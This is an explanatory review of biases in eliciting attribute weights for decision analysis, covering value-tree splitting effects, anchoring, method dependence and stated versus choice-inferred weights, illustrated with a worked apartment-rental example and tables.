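A master list can also make an objective look relevant merely by including it. But the students left about half of each list unticked, and the internship students gave an average of only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective that the researchers had added to the ratings. Bond and colleagues think their figures understate how much people leave out, because students matched objectives loosely. One student, for example, matched a wish for multicultural coworkers to the chance to interact with senior managers.

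This makes the splitting bias hard to interpret. A tenant might give the commute a weight of 0.43 as a whole, but a total of 0.50 when the walk has its own line. The increase corrects an omission if the extra line reminded them of something they hadn't considered, such as changing trains in the rain, but it is an error if they added weight only because there was one more line to fill in. An experimenter who shows the whole attribute to one group and its parts to another cannot tell which has happened, because the weights are the same in both cases.

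It would help to ask the same tenant to weight the whole commute again after seeing its parts. If the tenant has remembered a good reason to give the commute more weight, they should now give the whole commute 0.50 too. If they go back to 0.43 for the whole but keep 0.50 for the parts, they are being inconsistent, whatever they had forgotten earlier. This test assumes that the name of the whole and the list of its parts mean the same thing to people. Marttunen and colleagues cite a 1987 warning by Stillwell and others that they may not, because the label of a broad objective is often abstract and the attributes below it are concrete.

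Some analysts avoid the bias by hiding the parts until people have weighted the main objectives. This stops the detail from inflating the weights, but it also removes reminders of attributes that people might otherwise forget and so effectively give zero weight.

### Starting from equal weights

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) attributes the bias to a mental shortcut called anchoring and adjustment. People first share the weight equally among the attributes in each division of the tree, then adjust the weights toward their real preferences but stop too soon.

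A simple formula illustrates the idea for a list of n attributes:

stated weight = a/n + (1 − a) × true weight

Here, a is the share of the equal starting point that remains in the answer. When a is 0, the person adjusts fully, and when it is 1, they don't adjust at all. The example below uses an illustrative value of 0.4, not one estimated from data.

For example, a tenant might have true weights of 0.50 for rent, 0.40 for the commute and 0.10 for noise. As one of three items, the commute gets 0.4/3 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 0.37. If the analyst splits it into two equal parts, the list has four items and each part has a true weight of 0.20. Each part then gets 0.4/4 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.22, for a total of 0.44. With four equal parts, the total is 0.51.

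| | Rent | Commute (total) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Stated, commute as one item | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Stated, commute in two parts | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Stated, commute in four parts | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Rent matters most to this tenant, but the commute overtakes it as soon as the analyst splits it. If an attribute takes up k of the n lines on the list, the error in its total weight is:

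stated total − true weight = a × (k/n − true weight)

An attribute therefore gains when its share of the lines is larger than its share of the true weight, and loses when it is smaller. (A settings page for a language model with three controls for style and one for accuracy would have the same structure.)

The formula also pulls the weights toward equality, even when nobody has split an attribute. With the commute as one item, rent falls from 0.50 to 0.43 and noise rises from 0.10 to 0.19. Analysts call this the equalizing bias. On this account, it has the same cause as the splitting bias, because pulling every item toward an equal weight gives more total weight to an attribute listed as several items.

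If the model is right, an analyst can work backward from the stated weights to the true ones, but needs two sets of weights from each person. Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once hierarchically and once non-hierarchically.

The simplified formula shows why two sets of stated weights are enough to recover the true weight. Suppose cost has a true weight of 0.40 and three environmental attributes have 0.20 each. On a flat list, cost is one of four items and gets 0.34. In a tree that sets cost against the environment, it is one of two and gets 0.44. An analyst who sees only these stated weights knows that the starting point was 1/4 on the list and 1/2 in the tree. The gap of 0.10 must equal a × (1/2 − 1/4), so a is 0.4. The starting point therefore contributes 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10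 to the flat-list weight, and (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.6 gives the true weight of 0.40.

Jacobi and Hobbs concluded that the employees' weights showed a bias consistent with anchoring and adjustment. They also calculated how much value a decision maker would lose by relying on the stated weights instead of the corrected ones. However, the correction depends on the model's assumption that the starting point explains the whole difference between the two sets of weights. If someone also noticed in the flat list an environmental concern that they had overlooked at the top of the tree, the correction would remove some of their real preferences along with the bias.

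In the same example, each environmental attribute gets 0.22 on the flat list, which is slightly too much. In the tree, the environment as a whole gets 0.56, so each attribute gets 0.19, which is slightly too little. In hierarchical weighting, attributes in a large branch tend to get less weight each than attributes in a small one, which Marttunen and colleagues call the asymmetry bias. To avoid it, people would have to allow for the size of each branch when they weight the objectives, which few are likely to do unprompted. For example, if one objective has two attributes and another has five, and all seven matter equally, the larger objective needs two and a half times the weight of the smaller.

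### Averages and individuals

Much of the early evidence for these effects came from group averages. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that averages do not describe individual behaviour and tend to approach equal weights. If one person gives two attributes weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both attributes average 0.5, although neither person weighted them almost equally. In her dissertation, Pöyhönen shows a case where the average weights had a splitting bias but one of the participants included in them was perfectly consistent.

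The objection holds for equal weights but is weaker against the splitting bias. If the parts add up to the whole for every person in a group, they must also add up in the group's averages. So when the same people weight both versions of a tree and their averages show a large bias, at least some of them are biased. The averages don't show how many people are biased, how large each person's bias is, or whether others are biased in the opposite direction.

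Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute could either increase or decrease its weight. The decreases conflict with the simple anchoring formula, in which adding a part always gives the attribute a larger share of the lines and therefore a larger total.

Their explanation is that people's answers mainly reflect the rank of the attributes and only partly reflect the strength of preference that the theory requires. Normalization then raises the split attribute's total weight, because weights that must sum to one depend on how many other items there are. An extreme case is weighting by rank alone. One formula gives n points to the most important of n attributes, n − 1 to the next, down to 1, and divides by the total. As before, the original tenant gets 0.67 for rent and 0.33 for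 the commute. When the analyst splits the commute, the tenant ranks rent first, the train second and the walk third, which gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The commute's total weight has risen from 0.33 to 0.50, although the tenant answered every question correctly.

When weights are derived from ranks, splitting an attribute can also lower its total weight. Someone's true weights might be 0.30 for the commute, 0.25 for rent, 0.23 for size and 0.22 for noise. The commute ranks first of four attributes and gets a weight of 0.40. Splitting it into two equal parts of 0.15 puts them in the last two of five ranks, where they get 3 of the 15 points between them, for a total weight of 0.20.

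People who give numbers are usually less mechanical than this, but Pöyhönen found that they favour certain response scales and often move in nearly even steps from their starting number. Someone who scores three attributes 100, 90 and 80 has conveyed little more than a ranking, and the resulting weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 are also close to equal. The two accounts therefore overlap considerably. The rank-based account explains decreases in weight better, while the anchoring account offers a way to correct the weights. Pöyhönen proposed that many weighting biases stem from ranks and normalization, but said this still needed testing.

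### Can people learn to avoid it?

Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could remove the splitting bias. University students and local residents used differently structured trees to weight the attributes of a real decision about regulating the water in a lake and river system. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all residents showed it. The total weight residents gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of sub-attributes.

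Reminders alone don't easily explain this growth, because each new item would have to remind people of something about equally important. The anchoring formula with very little adjustment seems to fit better.

Some of the students may have succeeded without thinking any harder about how much the lake mattered to them. According to Marttunen and colleagues, some treated the task as a calculation exercise in which the aim was to minimize the bias, and someone who knows the rule can simply make the parts add up to the whole. The residents, whose views an analyst would want, may also have found the task too demanding. Pöyhönen reports an earlier experiment in which learning about the method did reduce biases, but the groups were small and she calls the results very preliminary.

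She also notes that these experiments resemble surveys, in which people answer questions on paper and nobody discusses the answers with them. The results are therefore a fairly direct warning about surveys, but they apply less to interviews in which an analyst spends an afternoon with a client and asks about odd answers.

### Weights in real decisions

Marttunen and colleagues looked for these effects in 230 sets of weights from 61 published analyses of environmental and energy decisions. They could not test for the splitting bias, because that would require the same people to weight two versions of a tree, or comparable groups to weight one version each. Most of the analyses used hierarchical weighting, so the asymmetry bias was the more likely problem.

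They compared the largest and smallest branches of uneven trees. In 71 per cent of 103 sets of weights, attributes in the smallest branch had more weight on average than those in the largest. This can be legitimate, because an analyst might leave a major concern such as total cost undivided and break another objective into many minor parts, in which case the attributes in the small branch should weigh more. It is more suspicious that in 32 per cent of the sets, the difference in weight per attribute roughly matched the difference in branch size. For example, if one branch had four times as many attributes as the other, each of them had about a quarter of the weight. People would produce this pattern if they gave both branches similar totals without regard to what was in them.

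In 20 sets of weights, the heaviest attribute was in a branch that did not have the highest total weight, and in 17 of these it was in the branch with the fewest attributes. This result adds less than it seems to, because it follows largely from arithmetic. A branch with a modest total can contain the heaviest attribute only if that total isn't divided among too many attributes.

Environmental objectives received an average weight of 0.38 in these analyses, and economic objectives 0.22. Marttunen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that many participants were particularly concerned about environmental and social effects, and few would have had to pay for the projects. The trees also contained more environmental attributes than economic ones, 5.7 on average compared with 3.1, which could suggest a splitting bias. However, the number of attributes has less influence in hierarchical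 weighting, because people weight the main objectives directly.

They found no sign of the equalizing bias in their test. In 96 sets of weights from trees with two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5 per cent of the sets were close to equal. They also cite the lack of a strong positive correlation between the lowest and highest weights, but this is poor evidence, because as weights that sum to one become more equal, the lowest rises and the highest falls.

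These figures rule out the idea that most people give everything the same weight, but not a partial pull toward equality. With three objectives and the illustrative value of 0.4 for a, stated weights of 0.43 and 0.15 would come from true weights of about 0.49 and 0.03. Someone could therefore overstate a minor objective's weight fivefold and still seem to distinguish clearly between objectives. An observer cannot detect this bias from the stated weights alone, which is why Jacobi and Hobbs collected two sets from each person.

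Weber and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grew with the number of attributes. Marttunen and colleagues count this against the equalizing bias, but the same caution applies, because the anchoring formula also produces this pattern. In the table above, the ratio rises from 2.2 with three items to 2.5 with four and 2.9 with six, counting each part of the commute separately. More direct evidence for the equalizing bias comes mainly from people dividing money among investments or probability among events. Marttunen and colleagues doubt that it applies fully to weights, and suspect that the bias is stronger when people have little interest in the decision, as students in an experiment might.

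### Balanced trees and cross-checks

Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest balanced trees, in which every objective has a similar number of attributes. This prevents an objective from gaining weight merely because the analyst knew more about it, but it does not remove the pull toward equal weights. If the analyst splits rent, the commute and noise into two parts each, the formula gives totals of 0.43, 0.37 and 0.19, the same as without splitting. The errors would vanish only if each objective's number of attributes were proportional to its true weight, and the analyst would need to know the true weights already to arrange that.

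Smaller trees also help. In all ten of the published analyses with more than 20 attributes, over two-thirds of the weights were 0.05 or less. In three large trees, the five to eight least important attributes together had as much weight as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues recommend looking for ways to simplify any tree with more than 15 attributes. Bond and colleagues' results are a reason to simplify only after people have seen a long list of objectives, since many of those left off a short list may be important.

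Pöyhönen recommends that the analyst ask extra questions during the weighting, such as what happens when an attribute is divided, and then discuss any inconsistency with the person. The tenant gave the commute 0.43 as a whole and 0.50 in parts, so the analyst could point out that the first answer implies a value of $300 for the full swing and the second implies $400. If seeing the walk on its own line reminded the tenant of something they dislike, they can justify the $400. If they can't think of a reason, the extra $100 probably came from splitting the attribute.

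## How the method of asking changes the weights

An analyst who has chosen the attributes and their ranges still has to decide how to ask for the weights, and people often give different weights under different methods. The difference is called procedure dependence when it is caused by the method and not by a change in the person's preferences.

Methods of asking for importance weights differ in the response scale they offer, the comparisons they require, and the starting point from which people adjust their answers. Researchers have trouble separating the effects of these differences on the weights, because changing the question usually changes the scale and the starting point too.

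### The numbers people choose from

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, compared five methods in an internet experiment with 407 people, most of them students. Each person thought of three jobs relevant to their own situation and chose two to five attributes for judging them. They then weighted the attributes by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs and the analytic hierarchy process, in random order.

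The methods gave different weights, and the researchers think this is mainly because people tend to move in nearly even steps from the number they start with. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who scores four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART, which starts at 10 for the least important attribute. Under swing weighting, which starts at 100 for the most important, the same person might use 100, 90, 80 and 70.

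| Rank of attribute | SMART score | SMART weight | Swing score | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.29 | 90 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.14 | 80 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.07 | 70 | 0.21 |

The ranking is the same, but the top attribute has seven times the weight of the bottom one under SMART and only 1.4 times under swing weighting.

The analytic hierarchy process allowed a more direct test. People using it rate how much more important one attribute is than another on a nine-step scale with verbal labels on some steps. On the original scale, "strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5. Some participants got a "balanced" scale on which the same label stood for 2.33. With two attributes, that label gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17 on the original scale, and 0.70 and 0.30 on the balanced one.

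Pöyhönen concludes that people used the labels equally often on both scales. Her figures show some adjustment, with 45 per cent of answers on the balanced scale stronger than "strongly more important", compared with 30 per cent on the original one. But the median answer was "strongly more important" on both scales, so the typical ratio fell by more than half because of the change in the number the researchers assigned to that phrase.

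Even direct rating and point allocation, which look like minor variants of each other, produce very different weights, as Doyle, Green and Bottomley found in a series of experiments. It is easy to imagine how this could happen. Someone who rates four attributes one at a time might give them 90, 80, 70 and 60, which become weights of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. The same person dividing 100 points might write 40, 30, 20 and 10. Doyle and colleagues could predict the differences from a simple model in which each method has its own consistent bias. (A settings page with separate sliders from 0 to 100 uses direct rating, and one that forces the sliders to sum to 100 uses point allocation.)

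In *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley and Doyle (2001) compared direct rating with two methods that fix a starting score, either 100 for the most important attribute or 10 for the least important. Each method had its own "signature", a typical profile of weights from the first rank to the last. If people's weights mostly follow the signature, the exact numbers add little information beyond the ranking. Participants liked the method that starts from 10 the least.

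In the internet experiment, all five methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of people and gave the same full ranking for 56 per cent. So for nearly a third of people, the choice of method could change which job came first, even with only three jobs. Participants also rated how well each method's scores reflected their opinions, from 1 (best) to 5, but the averages ranged only from 2.41 to 2.76, too close to show which method was right. Trade-offs got the worst average rating, but the experiment put them at a disadvantage because people had to imagine intermediate levels of attributes such as job security.

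### When methods agree

*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, 1991) compared ratio weighting, swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out on internal consistency, convergence and external validity. Its 200 participants weighted attributes for evaluating possible nuclear waste sites in the United States.

Internal consistency means that a person's rankings and numbers agree within one method. A tenant is inconsistent if they rank the $400 swing in rent above the swing in commuting but then offer to pay $450 for the commuting swing. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, people in the nuclear waste study found it difficult to give consistent trade-offs. Other researchers have still used trade-off weights as a standard for judging other methods.

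Borcherding and colleagues measured convergence, or how similar the weights from different methods are, by correlation. The correlation was highest between ratio and swing weights. The weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method, perhaps because people have little practice putting a price on the harms from nuclear waste.

Two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still imply different trade-off rates. The two sets in the table above have a correlation of 0.98, although one gives the top attribute half of the total weight and the other gives it less than a third. Correlation shows whether the weights rise and fall together from one attribute to the next, but it doesn't measure how spread out the weights are within each set, which determines the trade-off rates.

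*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982) showed that the spread of the weights can vary with the method, even when everyone does the same task with four attributes. Directly stated weights were closest together and weights from the analytic hierarchy process were furthest apart, but the methods ranked the options similarly.

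Methods can also agree because they share an error, so testing their external validity requires a standard outside the method. Preferences rarely have one that everyone accepts, so some researchers have used tasks with known answers. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite a 1989 experiment by Schoner and Wedley in which the real weights were known, and the analytic hierarchy process was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements*, did the same, comparing direct rating and point allocation on perceptual tasks. Such tasks can reveal how a method distorts numbers, but people have less to work out when they estimate a quantity they can see than when they decide what a shorter commute is worth.

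### Choosing and matching

People give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose between two options than when they fill in a missing amount to make the options equal, a task called matching. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described this difference, known as the prominence effect, in 1988.

Apartment A from the first example costs $1,100 and is 35 minutes from work. The analyst describes another apartment 15 minutes from work and asks what rent would make it exactly as good as A. The tenant says $1,300, which is $200 more to save 20 minutes, or $10 a minute. The analyst then offers a choice between A and the closer apartment at $1,280. The tenant's earlier answer implies that the closer apartment is now $20 better than A, but the tenant picks A because it is cheaper and rent matters more to this tenant than commute time.

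The tenant refused to pay $180 to save 20 minutes, which implies that a minute is worth less than $9 to them and that their weight on rent is above 0.60. Their matching answer gave 0.57. One common explanation is that people who have to choose look for a reason, and "it's better on what matters most" is easy to find. Matching requires them to state an amount, which they can't work out just from knowing which attribute matters most.

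People also give an attribute more weight when they have to answer in its units, an effect called scale compatibility that Delquié studied in trade-offs in 1993. Suppose the analyst again asks what rent would make an apartment 15 minutes from work as good as A. Because the answer is in dollars, the tenant pays more attention to dollars and says $1,260, which values a minute at $8. On another day, the analyst sets the closer apartment's rent at $1,300 and asks what commute would make it as good as A. The tenant now gives more weight to minutes and says 19, so saving 16 minutes is worth $200, or $12.50 a minute.

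| Question | Answer | Value of a minute | Weight on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rent makes the two equal? | $1,260 | $8.00 | 0.63 |
| What commute makes the two equal? | 19 minutes | $12.50 | 0.52 |

With consistent preferences, it would make no difference which blank the tenant filled in.

The two effects can bias the trade-off method in opposite directions. The person usually adjusts the most important attribute, so scale compatibility would give that attribute too much weight. But the method relies on matching, which gives that attribute less weight than the person's choices would. The net result could be too much or too little weight on that attribute.

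### Where the adjustment starts

SMART and swing weighting both give people a number to anchor on, which can make their weights too equal. Suppose one attribute should have four times the weight of another. Under SMART, the less important attribute gets 10 and the other should get 40, but a person who adjusts up from 10 and stops too soon might say 30, a ratio of 3 to 1. Under swing weighting, the more important attribute gets 100 and the other should get 25, but a person who adjusts down from 100 and stops too soon might say 40, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

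Sun and colleagues report that Rezaei found this pattern in 2021 in an estimation task with known answers. Both methods gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. This resembles the pull toward equal weights in value trees, except that the anchor is a score rather than an equal share. In a 2024 study, Rezaei and others compared SMART and swing weighting with the best-worst method, in which people compare the most important attribute with all the others, and then all the others with the least important one. The best-worst method produced less equal weights than SMART or swing weighting.

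The trade-off method has a starting level instead of a starting score, and stopping too soon inflates the weight of whichever attribute the person adjusts. Suppose the analyst starts the tenant's apartment with a 40-minute commute at $1,400 and lowers the rent until the tenant finds it as good as one at $1,400 with a 10-minute commute. The right answer is still $1,100. If the tenant stops at $1,150, the shorter commute appears to be worth only $250, so the weight on rent rises from 0.57 to 0.62 and the value of a minute falls to $8.33.

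Sun and colleagues tested this with an online questionnaire about apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), distance to work (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to a shopping centre (100 to 500 metres). They recruited 440 people in six European countries and analysed 336 responses after excluding unfinished and unusable ones. Most respondents ranked rent first.

The participants answered two kinds of trade-off questions. In the usual kind, they adjusted their most important attribute until the change was worth as much as a full swing in another attribute. In the reverse kind, they adjusted a more important attribute until the change was worth as much as a full swing in their least important one. With three attributes, the question comparing the most and least important belongs to both kinds, so three answers are enough to calculate two sets of weights for each person.

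The researchers also calculated a third set by the best-worst trade-off method, which finds the weights that come closest to satisfying all three answers at once. These were the averages:

| Questions used | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Reverse | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both combined | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The differences between the usual and reverse weights were statistically significant for all three attributes and in the direction that anchoring predicts. They look small but noticeably change trade-off rates. If the value functions are straight lines, someone with these average weights who ranks rent first and distance to work second would value living one kilometre closer to work at about €41 a month under the usual questions and €54 under the reverse ones.

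One participant's answers show where the conflict comes from. This person said that cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000 was worth as much as moving from 15 to 5 kilometres from work, and that cutting it to €1,200 was worth as much as the full swing in distance to the shops. On the person's value scale for rent, the swing in distance to the shops is therefore worth 60 per cent of the swing in distance to work. But the person also said that the swing in distance to the shops was worth as much as moving from 15 to 10 kilometres from work, which makes it worth only 50 per cent of the swing in distance to work.

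These results matter to analysts who choose the trade-off method because it responds well to changes in range. The method has its own bias, since a person's weights depend on which attribute the analyst asks them to adjust.

It is less clear whether anchoring is the cause, because scale compatibility also predicts too much weight for the adjusted attribute, since people answer in its units. Sun and colleagues varied which attribute people adjusted but not where the adjustment began. A study could separate the two explanations by having some people start at the worst level and work up while others start at the best level and work down. Anchoring would push the two groups' weights in opposite directions, while scale compatibility would push them in the same direction.

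In a separate study of value functions, Sun and colleagues found that the analyst's choice of starting point biased people's judgments, and that removing the starting point or adding an opposite one reduced the bias. They also describe a 1997 experiment by Buchanan and Corner on production scheduling, in which the starting solution affected the final result when people improved on it step by step, but not when they could explore the possible solutions freely.

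Sun and colleagues conclude that combining both kinds of question reduces the bias, because the errors go in opposite directions and may cancel out. This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The combined weights come from the same three answers, and the calculation always puts the ratio between the most important and middle attributes between the ratios from the two separate sets, so it would have produced a compromise whatever caused the disagreement. That compromise would be closer to the true ratio if the errors were similar in size, but nobody knew the participants' true weights.

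When there are only three attributes, the combined method reproduces the reverse weight for the least important one. It also takes more work than the usual method, requiring 17 trade-offs instead of nine when there are ten attributes.

### Are there true weights to find?

These experiments allow two interpretations. The tenant may have a stable preference, which every method measures with some error. Or the tenant may have only vague inclinations about rent and commuting, and form a more exact preference while answering the question.

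An analyst who accepts the first interpretation can treat each answer as a sum:

stated weight = true weight + bias of the method + random error

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, assume something like this when they infer people's values from their choices between mobile phone contracts. They suppose that each person has an "inherent preference model" U and chooses between options a and b with some randomness:

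probability of choosing a = exp(U(a)) / [exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b))]

In this model, someone who values two options equally picks each half the time, and the larger the difference in value, the more often they pick the one they value more. The model also uses response times, assuming that close decisions are slower. It can estimate a hidden preference from noisy choices, but it assumes that such a preference exists.

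If the tenant has a true weight, repeating a question should produce answers that scatter around the same value. Averaging them removes random error but not the method's bias. A tenant who gives $8 a minute when answering in dollars and $12.50 when answering in minutes should keep doing so on average, however often the analyst asks. An analyst who knows that the two questions distort the rate by the same proportion in opposite directions can infer that the true rate is $10.

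If the tenant constructs the preference while answering, there may be no true rate behind the two answers, and $10 is just a compromise between them. Early answers should depend heavily on the method and on which question came first. Later answers may become stable as the tenant remembers and builds on earlier ones. That stability would not show that the preference existed beforehand, and a different first question might have led to a different stable answer.

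Most researchers take a position between these extremes, according to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999). Its example is a first-time parent buying a stroller, who doesn't know whether a heavy one is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to manoeuvre. A parent who has already owned a heavy stroller knows they want a light one and how much that matters to them.

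Hoeffler and Ariely studied preferences that people could not have brought with them by having 84 students judge unpleasant noises. The noises differed in loudness, duration and how many points, worth money, students earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions at first, and others also heard the noises. Two further groups chose between pairs of noises and heard the one they picked. One of these groups had easy choices, because one noise in each pair paid more and was as good in every other way. The other group had to make trade-offs. Everyone then compared the same ten new noises in every possible pair.

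Preferences stabilized fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. Learning what the noises were like can't fully explain this, since the students with easy choices heard noises too. Working out how much extra noise to accept for more points seems to have helped in itself, which fits the idea that people construct preferences. The faster stabilization could also mean that these students got better at applying a preference they had formed on first hearing the noises.

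### Training people and reconciling their answers

The two interpretations also differ on what happens when an analyst asks people to resolve conflicting answers. If the tenant has a true weight, they should recognize which answer is closer to it, and different ways of reconciling the answers should produce roughly the same weight. If the tenant constructs the preference, reconciling the answers is part of constructing it, and the final weight may depend on which conflict the analyst raises first. An experiment could test this by randomizing the order of the questions and comparing the reconciled weights.

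*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (Anderson and Clemen, 2013) introduces a three-step process for helping people give better answers. People first train by applying a set of values they are given to tasks unrelated to their decision. They then practise the same kinds of judgment on a familiar decision of their own before turning to the decision at hand. Anderson and Clemen tried the process with two managers of oyster habitat to reduce the prominence effect, and the managers' final weights appeared to be free of it.

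A result from two people shows that the process can be carried out, but not how often it works. It is also compatible with both interpretations. Training on values supplied by someone else teaches people how to turn values into consistent answers, so the managers may have become better at reporting preferences they already had. Alternatively, they may have used the practice to construct preferences that were consistent across questions. To distinguish between the two interpretations, researchers would need to train several groups in different ways and see whether people with similar views ended up with similar weights.

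Most of the experiments on bias leave out reconciliation. Participants in the internet experiment could not revise their answers after finishing a method. The best-worst trade-off method normally includes a check for inconsistent answers and a chance to revise them, but Sun and colleagues omitted this step. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, 2026) includes such a check in a method that has people compare whole options with a best and a worst one. The check identifies unreliable judgments for revision before the analyst calculates any weights.

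Published applications are also a poor guide to how well reconciliation works. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) were surprised that none of them reported biases, and thought that analysts had ignored the risk. Pöyhönen attributes this to analysts not usually checking for biases. She considers all the methods equally acceptable if the analyst does check, but this underrates the differences in how well the methods respond to range.

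People can reconcile their answers without settling on a single number. In preference programming, a method Pöyhönen describes, they give a range for each weight and narrow it only until one option is clearly best. The tenant's two answers about rent and commuting put the value of a minute between $8 and $12.50. Apartment C costs $150 more than A and saves 20 minutes, so it is better than A for anyone who values a minute at more than $7.50. It also has the same commute as B at a lower rent. The tenant can therefore choose C without deciding which answer was right.

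## Stated weights compared with weights inferred from choices

Analysts can also infer weights by having the tenant rate apartments or choose between them, then calculating the weights that best reproduce the answers. Researchers have often treated these implied weights as the real ones and used them to test whether people can describe their own preferences. For a long time, the results suggested that people mostly can't. Newer studies suggest that people do this better than earlier work indicated, and they also make it less clear that stated weights should be judged against choices.

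### Calculating weights from ratings and choices

The older approach is regression on ratings. The tenant rates a few dozen apartments from 0 to 100, and the analyst finds the numbers b₁ and b₂ that come closest to reproducing the ratings:

rating = constant − b₁ × rent − b₂ × minutes + error

A perfectly consistent tenant gives apartments A and B 50 points each and apartment C 57. From enough ratings like these, the analyst finds that an extra dollar of rent lowers the rating by 0.143 points and an extra minute of commuting lowers it by 1.43, so the tenant values a minute at ten dollars. Over the full ranges of $400 and 30 minutes, that comes to 57 points for rent and 43 for the commute, or weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

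Choice-based conjoint analysis, a technique from marketing, works from choices instead. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used it to study how well people know their own weights. Their participants saw sets of three options and picked one from each. The analyst then estimates a utility for every level of every attribute, searching for values that would make the person's actual choices likely. For the tenant, the estimates might run from −1.0 at $1,400 to 1.0 at $1,000, and from −0.75 at 40 minutes to 0.75 at 10 minutes. The implied weight of an attribute is its share of these differences:

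implied weight of j = (highest utility on j − lowest utility on j) ÷ (sum of the same differences for all attributes)

The tenant's utilities span 2.0 for rent and 1.5 for the commute, which again gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43. Like a swing weight, an implied weight depends on the range. If the apartments in the study cost between $1,100 and $1,300, a consistent tenant's utilities for rent would span only 1.0, and the weight on rent would fall to 0.40 without the tenant having to think about ranges.

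Cash and Oppenheimer used six attributes with five levels each, which makes 30 utilities per person, and 14 choices are far too few to determine them. The usual remedy, hierarchical Bayesian estimation, also uses the choices of everyone else in the study. If a person's choices provide little information about how much they care about lot size, the estimate stays close to the sample average. This makes short questionnaires practical, but it also pulls unusual people's estimates toward the average. In Cash and Oppenheimer's three studies, no implied weight was below 0.5 per cent or above about 70 per cent. The formula also inflates low weights, because random error makes the highest estimated utility exceed the lowest even for an attribute that the person ignored.

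Comparing stated weights with weights inferred from choices can show whether people's accounts of their choices agree with a model of those choices. If they disagree, either the person's account or the model may be wrong. The weights may also differ because the person stated how important an attribute is in general, while the inferred weight applies to a particular range of its values.

### The case against self-insight

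In the early studies, people made a long series of judgments, often more than 100, and then said how heavily they had weighted each piece of information. Researchers compared these stated weights with weights estimated from the judgments by regression. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971, and its best-known conclusion is that people have poor insight into their own weights, overstating the influence of minor attributes and understating how much they rely on one or two major ones.

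Six years later, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued more broadly in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and are sometimes unaware that something affected what they did. In their studies, people could not accurately report what had influenced their judgment of a film or their choice of socks. On this view, people explain their choices using general ideas about what would influence anyone. But someone who misses an influence nobody pointed out can still know whether rent or commuting time mattered more to them when choosing from a table that listed both.

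The tendency to overstate minor attributes fits the pull toward equal weights in value trees, so it may well be real. Part of it could also come from how a researcher measures importance, for example as the share of the variation in a person's ratings that an attribute explains. If the attributes vary independently and by similar amounts on their value scales, this share is proportional to the square of the weight. For the tenant with weights of 0.50 for rent, 0.40 for the commute and 0.10 for noise, the shares would be 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. A tenant who correctly stated 0.10 for noise would therefore appear to overstate it about fourfold.

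Recent researchers have other complaints about the early work. Cash and Oppenheimer think that making more than 100 judgments probably tired people and pushed them toward simple rules they wouldn't normally use. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, object that the early researchers mostly tested small groups of undergraduates and assumed that everyone combines attributes additively. If a tenant looks only at rent but sometimes clicks on the wrong apartment, an additive model will probably find small weights on other attributes, and the tenant's accurate report, "I only looked at the rent", will count as a mistake.

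Some newer evidence, however, counts against self-knowledge. Bilovich (2018), in *Beyond Introspection*, studied familiar groceries such as milk and eggs, and checked that people's hypothetical choices closely matched purchases at a large British supermarket chain. Different ways of asking people for weights produced conflicting rankings, with different attributes in first place. Weights inferred from choices predicted decisions better than stated weights did, even among shoppers who said they cared about ethical attributes. People in urban Pakistan, however, could report their political attitudes toward the United States fairly well.

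Familiarity with a product evidently doesn't guarantee that people know why they buy it. Someone who picks up the same milk every week may not compare attributes at the shelf, and so may have little to report. People have done better at reporting their weights for choices like choosing a home, which usually involves deliberately comparing several attributes.

### Predicting choices from another day

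In their first study, Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 people imagine buying a home. The homes differed in commute time, size, mortgage cost, school quality, attractiveness and lot size. In each of two sessions, 24 to 48 hours apart, people chose from 14 sets of three homes and then divided 100 per cent among the six attributes to show how much each had influenced those choices. The second session used new sets of homes.

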